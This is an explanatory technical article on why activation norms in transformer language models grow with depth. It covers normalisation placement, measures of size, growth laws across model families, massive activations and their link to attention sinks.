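# Why activation norms grow with depth in transformers, and why the last layers behave differently

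## The residual stream, normalisation layers and measures of size

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the network revises layer by layer and finally uses to predict the next token. In most trained transformers, this vector's norm, or length, grows through the layers, and the last few layers depart from the earlier pattern in size, spread and function. Researchers have explained the growth as simple arithmetic, as something useful that training produces, and as a flaw that leaves the deep layers with little effect. Each explanation depends on where the network rescales its vectors.

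### One token's path through the network

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system with two stacks of six layers and vectors of 512 coordinates. Most language models today use a single stack. An embedding table supplies each token's starting vector, and the original design adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. Each layer then applies two sub-layers. The attention module combines information from the token's position and others, and the feed-forward module, or MLP, works on each position separately. The network adds each sub-layer's output to the token's current vector, coordinate by coordinate, and passes the sum on.

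Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Other papers write "hidden state", "activation" or "embedding" for the same thing. If h₀ is the starting vector, and aₗ and mₗ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer l, the stream after L layers is

h_L = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L)

GPT-2 XL, the largest model in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford et al., 2019), has 48 layers, so it adds 96 sub-layer outputs to its residual stream. Each sub-layer computes its output from the sum so far, so a change to an early output will usually change the later ones too.

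After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score (a logit) for every item in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Elhage and colleagues consider the limiting case of a transformer with no layers. The embedding goes straight to the unembedding, so the best the model can do is reproduce how often one token follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Any better prediction depends on the vectors that the sub-layers add.

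### LayerNorm, RMSNorm and the gain

Real transformers also contain normalisation layers, which bring a vector to a standard size. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Khara and colleagues, 2025) calls them an essential component of virtually all transformer language models, but argues that a finished model can run without them.

The older form is LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) proposed in *Layer Normalization*. For a vector x with d coordinates it computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of those d numbers and returns

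LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

where ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors with one entry per coordinate. In practice, as Kan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, the denominator also contains a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean does little good and dropped it:

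RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

Their version performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 per cent, depending on the model. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that it has since largely replaced LayerNorm. Apart from the bias, the two operations give the same result on a vector whose mean is zero.

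The gain starts at 1 in every coordinate, and at that point the output has length √d, whatever the length of the input. Training then changes the gain, which stretches this sphere of possible outputs into an ellipsoid, as Kan and colleagues state formally. The length of a "normalised" vector therefore depends on the gain and need not be √d. A matrix multiplication usually follows the normalisation layer, and multiplying the gain into that matrix leaves the network's output unchanged. A comparison of weights between early and late layers therefore depends on whether the weights already include the gains.

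### Post-LN, Pre-LN and Peri-LN

Designs differ in where they put these operations. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, write the main designs in a common notation. Below, Sub stands for either type of sub-layer and Norm for LayerNorm or RMSNorm.

| Design | Update rule | Where the stream is unnormalised |
|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | x ← Norm(x + Sub(x)) | Only between an addition and the Norm right after it |
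| Pre-LN | x ← x + Sub(Norm(x)) | From the embedding to the final norm |
| Peri-LN | x ← x + Norm(Sub(Norm(x))) | From the first addition to the final norm |

In Post-LN, the 2017 design, every sub-layer passes on a vector of standard size, so the stream does not grow in length from layer to layer. The simple sum above does not hold for Post-LN, because each Norm rescales everything already in the stream together with the newest output.

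Pre-LN, which replaced Post-LN mainly because it is easier to train, moves the normalisation off the main path. Each sub-layer receives a normalised copy of the stream, and its output is added to the unnormalised stream. The sum can have any length, so Pre-LN models need one more normalisation layer between the last layer and the unembedding. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) includes this final layer in its definition of Pre-LN, and *Normalized Transformer* (Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) explains that it is needed because the lengths of the token vectors can vary a great deal after so many additions.

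Kim and colleagues coined the name Peri-LN for an arrangement they found already in use in the open models Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. Peri-LN keeps the Norm on the sub-layer's input and adds a second one on its output. The main path stays unnormalised, as in Pre-LN, but the gain of the output norm controls the size of what each sub-layer adds to it. The full definition also includes a norm on the embedding before the first layer.

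### What a longer stream changes

Ba and colleagues showed that LayerNorm gives the same output for a vector and any positive multiple of it. Multiplying x by 10 also multiplies μ and σ by 10, so the factor cancels. The same is true of RMSNorm. The small constant in the denominator matters only for very short vectors.

Take a stream with four coordinates, (7, 1, −1, −7). Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 5, so with a gain of 1 a Pre-LN sub-layer receives (1.4, 0.2, −0.2, −1.4). Now make the stream ten times longer: (70, 10, −10, −70). The standard deviation is 50, and the sub-layer receives (1.4, 0.2, −0.2, −1.4) again. From the same input it computes the same output. (An attention module depends on other positions as well, but the network normalises each of those separately, so the argument carries over.)

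Suppose that output is (1, −7, 7, −1). Adding it to the short stream gives (8, −6, 6, −8), which points 45 degrees away from the old direction. Adding it to the long stream gives (71, 3, −3, −71) and turns the stream by less than 6 degrees. The next sub-layer would receive about (1.13, −0.85, 0.85, −1.13) from the short stream, where two of the four coordinates have changed sign. It would receive about (1.41, 0.06, −0.06, −1.41) from the long stream, which is close to what the previous sub-layer received.

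So the length of a Pre-LN stream doesn't affect what a sub-layer receives. It doesn't affect the logits either, because the final norm removes it before the unembedding. But an output of a given size changes the direction of a longer stream less, as Csordás and colleagues point out. A network could compensate with larger outputs in later layers, but one has to measure trained networks to find out whether they do.

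### Norm, coordinate variance and relative update

The norm of a vector, ‖x‖, is its Euclidean length: the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Its coordinate variance is σ², the variance of the d numbers inside that one vector. When the mean of the coordinates is zero,

‖x‖ = √d · σ

In the example, the norm is √4 × 5 = 10. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 coordinates, so the factor is 40, and a standard deviation of 2.5 corresponds to a norm of 100. When the mean is not zero, the relation becomes ‖x‖² = d(σ² + μ²), and the root mean square, ‖x‖/√d, is safer to report. In Pre-LN models with LayerNorm, one can remove this complication by centring the stream in advance, which changes no predictions because every Norm subtracts the mean anyway. In RMSNorm models, centring the stream can change the predictions.

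Measures of size are easy to confuse. Variance scales with the square of the norm, so when a stream's norm grows tenfold, its coordinate variance grows a hundredfold, and the growth looks twice as steep on a logarithmic plot of variance as on one of the norm. The norm also depends on the model's width. Coordinates with a standard deviation of 1 give a norm of about 22.6 in the 512-coordinate transformer of 2017 and 40 in GPT-2 XL, although the typical coordinate is the same size in both.

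The relative update is the norm of a sub-layer's output divided by the norm of the stream it is added to. Csordás and colleagues compute ‖a‖/‖h‖ for attention and ‖m‖/‖h + a‖ for the MLP, because the attention output has already been added to the stream when the MLP runs. For a whole layer they use ‖a + m‖/‖h‖. In the four-coordinate example, the relative update is 1 for the short stream and 0.1 for the long one.

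If the output is at right angles to the stream, as it is there, the relative update equals the tangent of the angle through which the stream turns. For outputs in other directions, a relative update r below 1 gives only an upper limit of arcsin r on that angle, and an output that points exactly along the stream does not turn it at all. Csordás and colleagues therefore also report the cosine similarity between output and stream. They interpret a value near zero as adding something new, a positive value as strengthening what is already there, and a negative value as partly erasing it. They acknowledge that this interpretation is rough, because a single output can erase one thing and add another.

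### Two meanings of "variance"

Coordinate variance is a measure of size. Other papers use "variance" for something quite different. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, collected the vectors that one token type, such as "once", has in many different sentences, and measured how far those vectors spread around their average. This is across-context variance. Let Q be the mean squared norm of the collected vectors, M the squared norm of their average, and V the across-context variance summed over all coordinates. Then

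Q = M + V

A token type whose vector is (7, 1, −1, −7) in every context has a coordinate variance of 25 and an across-context variance of zero. Suppose that half of its contexts produce (1, −7, 7, −1) instead. Each vector still has a coordinate variance of 25 and Q is still 100, but the average vector is now (4, −3, 3, −4), so M is 50 and the across-context variance V has risen from 0 to 50.

Real tokens differ in the same way. In the sixth layer of BERT, a Post-LN model with 768 coordinates, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that Q was nearly equal for "once" (494.1) and "winked" (485.6), but the across-context variance was 254.2 for "once" and only 81.1 for "winked". A reader who treated the variance as a measure of size would wrongly conclude that "once" had much longer vectors than "winked".

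The opposite mistake, which is harder to spot, is to take a larger V as evidence that contexts are easier to tell apart. Multiplying every vector in a layer by 10 raises V a hundredfold without making the contexts any more distinguishable. When the stream grows with depth, across-context variance therefore tends to rise for that reason alone, so a fair comparison between layers needs a ratio such as V/Q.

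Kan and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by giving the two quantities different names. Their "entry-wise" variance measures the spread among the numbers in a hidden state for one input, and their "data-wise" variance measures how one number varies across the dataset. These do not exactly match the quantities above, because the entry-wise variance pools all the tokens of the input and the data-wise variance does not hold the token type fixed.

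### Growth over layers and growth over training

"Norm growth" is ambiguous too. It can mean that the stream is longer at layer 40 than at layer 10 of one finished model, or that something in the model gets larger during training. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) use it in the second sense, for the weights, in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*. Over 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a model with 220 million parameters, they found that the norm of the weights rose in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. It rose faster in later layers, which hints at a link with depth. But they also trained small Pre-LN and Post-LN language models, and the weights grew in all of them. Weights can therefore grow even in a Post-LN model, which returns the stream to a standard size after every addition.

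Activations can also grow during training. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman and colleagues (2023) found that the root mean square of a transformer block's output depends mainly on the learning rate, which sets the step size of each training update. They also point out that in Pre-LN models, the final norm scales the gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights, by the reciprocal of its input's root mean square. If the last stream vector becomes ten times longer, the gradient that reaches the layers below through the final norm is ten times smaller, other things being equal.

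A claim about how norms change with depth has to compare layers at the same checkpoint, because an untrained network already has its own profile of norms across layers, and training can change that profile. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, Kim and colleagues plotted the variance of the hidden states against depth at several points between initialisation and 6.3 billion tokens of training.

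## How norms change with depth in trained models

In GPT-2 XL, the norm of the residual stream jumps over the first few layers and then grows steadily. From layer 5 to layer 41 of 48, it grows by about 4.5% per layer, or almost a factor of 5 in total. The average norm rises from about 30 at the bottom of the network to more than 200 at the top. These figures come from 2023 measurements on dozens of prompts, a few handwritten and the rest generated by GPT-4 to resemble GPT-2's training text. They exclude the first token position, which holds an end-of-text marker whose vector is much longer than the others and follows a different curve.

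The outputs of the sub-layers also grow with depth. MLP outputs are larger than attention outputs throughout, and their norm grows at about the same 4.5 per cent per layer, from roughly 10 to roughly 100. Attention outputs grow at a similar rate until about layer 30 and then level off, so the MLPs account for most of what the later layers add. Later layers also have larger weights, which is relevant to what causes the growth.

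OPT models from the same period also follow this curve over long stretches, but some other models do not. In GPT-2 small (12 layers) and DistilGPT-2 (6 layers), the norm grows faster than exponentially, so the growth factor rises with depth. The standard deviation of the coordinates in GPT-2 small goes from about 2 after the first layer to almost 16 after the last. In some GPT-Neo and Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, the norm falls in the last two layers.

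A fall is harder to produce than a rise. If a layer adds a vector f to the stream x, then

‖x + f‖² = ‖x‖² + 2x·f + ‖f‖²

A layer output f at right angles to the residual stream x always lengthens the stream. The stream gets shorter only if x·f is below −‖f‖²/2, so f must point partly in the opposite direction to x. The layer must also get the size of f about right, although it receives only a normalised copy of x.

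### Telling growth laws apart

Exponential growth means that each layer multiplies the norm by the same factor. Under linear growth, each layer adds the same amount to the norm. Under square-root growth, each layer adds the same amount to the squared norm, so the coordinate variance rises linearly with depth. Independent outputs of equal size would produce square-root growth because, as *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out, the expected squared norm of a sum of L independent unit-length outputs is L.

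On a logarithmic axis, exponential growth is a straight line, while the other two laws give curves that flatten. A linear axis is easy to misread because exponential growth looks flat at first and then seems to shoot up. For example, a norm that grows exponentially by a factor of 100 across the network has reached only 32 per cent of its final value three quarters of the way through.

The growth laws are hard to tell apart in networks with few layers, whatever axis scale is used. At 4.5 per cent per layer, the norm grows by a factor of 1.62 over 11 layers, and a straight line between the same end points is only 3 per cent higher than the exponential curve at the midpoint. Over 36 layers, the straight line is 33 per cent higher at the midpoint.

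The norms that *GEMS* (2026), a paper on steering models by adding vectors to the residual stream, lists for one unmodified run on one prompt allow a direct test:

| Layers | Norm | Increase in norm | Increase in squared norm | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 2.09 to 8.38 | 6.29 | 66 | 4.01 |
| 8 to 16 | 8.38 to 12.08 | 3.70 | 76 | 1.44 |
| 16 to 24 | 12.08 to 35.30 | 23.22 | 1,100 | 2.92 |

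The third column would be constant if growth were linear, the fourth if it followed a square-root law, and the fifth if it were exponential, but none of them is. The square-root law fits the first 16 layers fairly well, but the next eight add more than fourteen times as much to the squared norm. Growth averages 12.5 per cent per layer over the 24 layers, but the averages for the three stretches are 19, 5 and 14 per cent.

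In a second run, the experimenters added a steering vector to the residual stream at layers 9 to 20, which made its norm 3.39 times that of the unmodified stream at layer 20. Over the next five layers, with no further intervention, the unmodified stream's norm grew by 19.65, almost doubling, while the steered stream's grew by 6.10, or 9 per cent. By layer 31 the ratio had fallen to 1.09. These layers therefore did not multiply every stream's norm by the same factor, so exponential growth does not show that each layer acts as a multiplier.

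The choice of average matters mainly because of the first token. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the norm at the first position peaks at layer 2, at 310 times the norm elsewhere. If the first vector in a 100-token prompt has norm 310 and the other 99 have norm 1, the median is 1 but the mean is 4.09, so a plot of the mean would show a fourfold jump that 99 of the tokens do not undergo. In Gemma-3-12B the ratio was only 11, but it still affected a measure of how similar the model's layers were to one another. Gemma-3-12B stood out from the fifteen other models on this measure until Gahtan and colleagues rescaled every token's vector to the same length before averaging.

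The mean and median norms of ordinary tokens should be close. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports tightly concentrated norms in seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

### Current open models

Shin (2026), in *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models*, measured the median norm of the last token over 36 prompts, which avoids the first-token problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, the median grew from 40.8 at layer 7 to 547.3 at layer 28, the last layer, an average of 13 per cent per layer. Every embedding vector had a norm below 1.11, so the first seven layers lengthened the vector more than 36-fold, compared with 13-fold for the other 21, and a single exponential cannot fit both stretches. Llama-3.1-8B had much shorter vectors, with a median of 28.1 at layer 24 and about 74 at the deepest layer that Shin sampled.

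In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the last token's vector before every sub-layer of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 text samples. The distance between consecutive vectors was fairly constant in the early layers and increased most steeply in the final third of the layers.

Csordás and colleagues measured the relative update instead, using ten school maths problems. In Llama 3.1 70B it held steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B models behaved similarly. This is consistent with the previous result because the updates get longer in absolute terms, but the stream lengthens proportionally more. A relative update of r can lengthen the stream by a factor of at most 1 + r, so when the relative update drops, the maximum growth per layer drops too.

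The Qwen3 models are less uniform. Csordás and colleagues found that later layers kept more of their relative size than in Llama, particularly in the 14B model, and that in the 32B model the early layers contributed less than the late ones. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) averages norms over the tokens of written-out reasoning and describes two stages across the Qwen3 family, in which norms are low and fairly stable until about the last quarter of the layers, then rise sharply. This may be a real change of regime, but exponential growth plotted on a linear axis would also look like two stages. The paper also reports larger norms when a model reasons step by step than when it answers directly, with the widest gap in the later layers, so how norms change with depth depends partly on the text.

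Published growth rates may describe only some of a model's layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) gives a growth factor of 1.326 per layer for Qwen3-8B-Base. Over all 36 layers that would compound to about 26,000, but the paper reports total growth of only 4.4 across the layers it analysed, so the rate can only describe a short stretch. Its figure for GPT-2 small, 1.111, is also well below the average of about 1.21 implied by the standard deviations above. Different stretches should give different rates in a model whose growth speeds up with depth.

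*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) describes the growth as exponential in all the models it examines. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, it reports a mean norm of 9.26 at layer 0 and 941.86 at layer 31. The model has only 16 layers, so the numbering probably counts sub-layers. These two values alone can't show that the growth is exponential, since other growth curves could also pass through them. The mean of 942 is also much higher than the median of 74 in the larger Llama, perhaps partly because very long first-token vectors raise the mean.

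The best evidence for exponential growth in a newer model comes from a 46-layer Gemma. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports mean norms of 940 at layer 0, 3,300 at layer 12, 19,400 at layer 31 and 29,200 at layer 42. Growth is close to exponential up to layer 31, averaging 11 per cent per layer from layer 0 to layer 12 and 10 per cent from layer 12 to layer 31. It then slows to 4 per cent per layer.

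Comparable figures are scarce for mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs, and for hybrid models, which replace some attention modules with cheaper alternatives. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, state that hidden-state norms grow by orders of magnitude with depth, but they measured the gains of the normalisation layers instead, in 16 models that include both types. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) found that weight norms tend to rise with depth in open mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral-8x7B. Larger gains and weights make larger outputs likely, but they are not measurements of the residual stream's norm.

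### How the profile forms during training

Kim and colleagues measured coordinate variance on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. At the start of training, the variance in their 1.5-billion-parameter Pre-LN model rose roughly linearly with depth, so the norm grew roughly as the square root of depth. As training went on, the variance in the deeper layers became extremely large, and they describe the resulting profile as exponential. The variance in the Post-LN model stayed flat with depth throughout training, and the Peri-LN model changed much less than the Pre-LN model.

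So the steep profile is not present at initialisation. Any explanation must cover what training changes and why the change is larger in deep layers than in shallow ones.

For Peri-LN, Kim and colleagues reason that if the output norm gives every sub-layer output the same variance, each one adds a constant amount and the total variance grows linearly with depth. But the output norm's gains are trainable, and in their 400-million-parameter Peri-LN model, the gains started near 1 and gradually came to differ with depth. The 46-layer Gemma may be Gemma 2 27B, which has the same number of layers and uses Peri-LN. If so, it suggests that such differences can make the growth in variance far from linear. The square of its mean norm rises by about 0.8 million per layer up to layer 12, 19 million per layer from layer 12 to layer 31, and 43 million per layer from layer 31 to layer 42.

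The overall scale of activations can keep drifting after the early phase of training. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) tracked models with widths from 128 to 4,096 and found that the norms of attention and MLP outputs were still growing late in training, with the embedding outputs growing to match. The paper attributes this to normalisation, which cancels any factor common to the embedding and all later outputs, so nothing constrains the overall scale. A difference in absolute norm between two models may therefore mostly reflect how long each one trained.

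### Differences between model families

Norm growth over most of the depth is the only pattern that holds in every Pre-LN and Peri-LN model family measured so far. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) found a correlation of at least 0.96 between norm and depth in every model it tested, and exactly 1.00 in four Qwen models of different sizes. An exact 1.00 for such steep growth suggests a rank correlation, which would mean that the norm rises at every layer but would not indicate how fast.

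The amount of growth varies widely between models. In the same paper, the norm grew 90- to 190-fold in the Qwen and Llama models, but only 7-fold in Pythia-12B and 5-fold in Gemma-2-2B. Growth also differs between models of different sizes in the same family. In the 46-layer Gemma, the norm grew 31-fold by layer 42. These are norms of centroids, each the average of many vectors for one concept. Averaging removes variation across contexts, so the norms of single tokens may grow by different factors.

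Models whose activation norms grow by a smaller factor often start with longer vectors. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compared norms at five layers, not including the last ones, and found that they grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. At each of those layers, though, the GPT-J and Pythia streams were between 4.8 and 20.1 times as long as Llama's. The length of the starting vector probably explains part of the difference in growth. An output of norm 5 at right angles to a stream of norm 1 makes the stream about five times as long, but the same output lengthens a stream of norm 50 by only half a per cent. A growth factor measured from the embedding therefore depends heavily on the embedding's norm.

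Norm curves are more alike across model families in shape than in height. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the first and last layers change the norm a lot and the middle layers change it little. The early jumps in GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B fit that pattern. Attention also contributes less than the MLPs in the second half of GPT-2 XL and the Llama 3.1 models.

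In the last few layers, the families differ even in the direction of change. The relative update rises again in Llama 3.1, while the norm falls in some GPT-Neo and Pythia models. In the 46-layer Gemma, the mean norm drops from 29,200 at layer 42 to 25,100 at layer 43, the only large fall in the network, and then rises to 42,900 at the final layer. Gemma's final normalisation acts after the last layer, so it cannot have caused this drop, although *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* attributes the drop to it. It might have affected the final layer's value, since some software applies the final normalisation before returning that layer's vector.

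## A few tokens and coordinates with very large activations

A single token with a very large norm, such as the first token in Llama-3.1-8B, can distort the mean norm of a prompt, and it distorts the average coordinate variance even more. If 99 tokens have residual streams of norm 100 and one has a norm of 10,000, the median norm is 100 and the mean is 199, but the mean squared norm is 101 times an ordinary token's squared norm.

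The same token can also make growth in the other tokens look smaller in an average. If the norms of the 99 ordinary tokens grow by 4.5 per cent per layer for 20 layers while the long one stays at 10,000, the ordinary norms rise by a factor of 2.4, but the mean norm over all 100 tokens rises by a factor of only 1.7. The effect is stronger with squared norms, which rise by a factor of 5.8 for the ordinary tokens while the mean over all 100 rises by less than 5 per cent.

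In most trained language models, a few tokens have activation vectors with very large norms, and nearly all of that norm comes from very large values in a handful of coordinates. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values "massive activations" in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*.

### Which tokens and which coordinates

Sun, Chen and colleagues count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. In Mixtral-8x7B, the largest was 7,100 and the median was 0.3. Values in LLaMA2-70B exceeded 15,000. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that activations in Gemma-3 can exceed about 65,500, the largest number the float16 format can hold.

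Massive activations are also very rare. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations per layer, of which at most four are massive. These occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. Two coordinates of 2,622 and 1,547 are enough to give a vector a norm above 3,000. By comparison, if the model's 4,096 coordinates were normally distributed with a median magnitude of 0.2, the norm would be about 19.

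The positions of massive activations differ between models. LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2 have them only at the first token, while Mixtral also has them at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of". Which token comes first hardly matters. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put every vocabulary item in the first position of seven Llama and Qwen models, and more than 98 per cent of the items developed massive activations there. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training. Items placed later in a text rarely developed massive activations. In Mistral-7B, according to *House of Cards* (2024), massive activations can appear at the first full stop instead of the first token, but they move to the start if the text begins with a beginning-of-sequence marker.

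The coordinates stay the same from text to text within one model, but chance during training seems to determine which ones they are. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed in their random seed. The versions shared none of their three coordinates with the largest activations, which were 357, 130 and 966 in the standard version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the last.

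Massive activations differ from outlier features, which are coordinates that take large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them had massive activations.

### A sudden rise in an early layer

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear in the output of layer 2 and keep nearly the same value until layer 30 of 32. In LLaMA2-13B, they appear at layer 4. A single layer produces them, so they cannot have accumulated gradually.

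Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced both the rise and the later fall to particular sub-layers. In their numbering, odd numbers are attention modules and even numbers are MLPs:

| Model | Number of sub-layers | Sub-layers that add the large values | Sub-layers that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
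| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

An early MLP causes the rise in every case. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for Qwen3-4B, where the first token's activations increase several hundredfold at layer 7.

The MLPs in these models can amplify so strongly because they multiply two linear functions of their input. Doubling the relevant part of the input can therefore quadruple the output. Normalisation fixes the input's overall size, so the amplification depends on its direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the output in the affected coordinates depends almost entirely on the square of the input's component along one direction. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, which brings it near that direction.

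Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this. The derivation assumes that the MLP's activation function passes its input through almost unchanged, which they found approximately true in only one of six models. They trace the rise to a single input coordinate instead. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 had a value of 8.8 at the first token and about 1 or less in magnitude at the others, and the MLP turned that moderate input into outputs of about 400. When they fed the MLP random vectors, massive activations appeared if they placed a vector's largest value in coordinate 894, but not if they placed it in coordinate 0 or 1742.

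Both accounts involve an early MLP that is extremely sensitive to one feature of its input, but a model can develop massive activations without any MLPs. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The largest activation reached 3,818 in the standard design and 637 when they replaced every MLP with another attention module. In the model without MLPs, the activation grew over several layers.

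### The plateau and the late fall

Once a large value is in the residual stream, it stays there until a later layer subtracts it. The middle sub-layers of the Llama and Qwen models add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the affected coordinates. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes networks without residual connections, in which massive activations still arise early but mostly do not persist into later layers.

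This doesn't explain why no middle layer learns to do the subtraction. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) examined four models with between 135 million and 2.56 billion parameters and found that most of the matrices that read the stream respond unusually weakly to the massive coordinates, while the matrices that write to the stream can still change them. The layers therefore have little information to use in correcting these values. When the researchers trained a model whose attention value matrices had to respond to every coordinate, the massive activations shrank but did not disappear, and other matrices became less sensitive to them instead.

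Because of these large activations, the norm of the first token in the 2023 measurements of GPT-2 XL rises steeply in the early layers, levels off, and then falls with each layer after about layer 35. The norms of ordinary tokens keep growing through those last layers. Padding tokens follow the same curve as the first token.

One suggested explanation for those measurements is that the first token's vector was the same every time, so training could fit later layers to its actual length. The first token cannot attend to anything before it, and in those tests it was always the same end-of-text marker. It is usually hard for a layer to shorten the stream, because normalisation removes the stream's length from the layer's input.

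Later measurements support this conjecture. Over 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6, so adding a constant 1,277.5 would cancel about 99 per cent of it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed the cancellation directly, finding that the late sub-layers in the table write values of matching size and opposite sign.

Researchers have found that after massive activations rise, the vectors of the different tokens that have them point in almost exactly the same direction. So the vector is predictable even when the token varies. This would explain how late layers can cancel massive activations at a full stop in the middle of a text, even though the full stop attends to earlier tokens.

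The late fall can also make averages misleading. If the last layers reduce the norm of the long token in the opening example from 10,000 to 100, the mean norm drops from 199 to 100, even though the other 99 tokens don't change. A similar effect might cause the dip in the 46-layer Gemma's mean norm at layer 43.

### The link to attention sinks

An attention head's weights over the current and earlier tokens must add up to 1, even when none of those tokens is relevant. Many heads put most of the weight on a token that contributes almost no content, called an attention sink. The sink is usually the first token or another token with massive activations.

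Normalisation links these very large activations to attention sinks. It divides the token's whole vector by its very large root mean square, which leaves a few sizeable coordinates and pushes the rest close to zero. The result is nearly the same vector in every text, so an attention head can easily learn to attend to it. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sink tokens in LLaMA2-7B add nearly the same vector to every token that attends to them, much like a constant bias.

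LLaMA2-7B depends on its massive activations, which are nearly constant across inputs. Setting them to zero at layer 2 reduced average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent, while replacing them with their average values left accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.94 per cent.

Attention sinks can form without massive activations, although the order in which the two appear is consistent with massive activations causing sinks. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama. But when Sun, Canziani and colleagues added a normalisation layer after each sub-layer of their 7-billion-parameter model, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while the share of attention heads with a sink fell only from 46.0 to 44.7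 per cent. The model also predicted text slightly better.

Most massive activations and attention sinks disappear when each head has another way to contribute little. With a learned gate that scales attention outputs according to the current vector, the largest activation was about 200 and only 4.5 to 6.4 per cent of heads had a sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also reports a maximum of 378 with gated attention, compared with 17,536 in the baseline. However, *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that massive activations still appeared in a model with separate storage, in the form of a second residual stream protected from overwriting.

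### How massive activations develop during training

McClendon and colleagues trained models with 51, 203 and 380 million parameters and also analysed checkpoints of Pythia models. They tracked the largest coordinate at the layer where it stood out most from the median, because activations in small models often stay below the threshold of 100.

In the 51-million-parameter model, nearly all sizeable coordinates of the sink token grew and then shrank during training. The turning point depends on weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. When training continued from a checkpoint near the peak without weight decay, the median activation kept rising. With weight decay and a constant learning rate, the median fell by 11 per cent, but the largest activation only levelled off. The result is therefore clearer for the overall scale than for the massive activation itself.

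Stronger weight decay also made the peak lower and earlier. The height of the peak was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, so quadrupling λ roughly halves the peak. In the much larger models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained, weight decay likewise reduced the largest activation, from 12,275 to 3,818.

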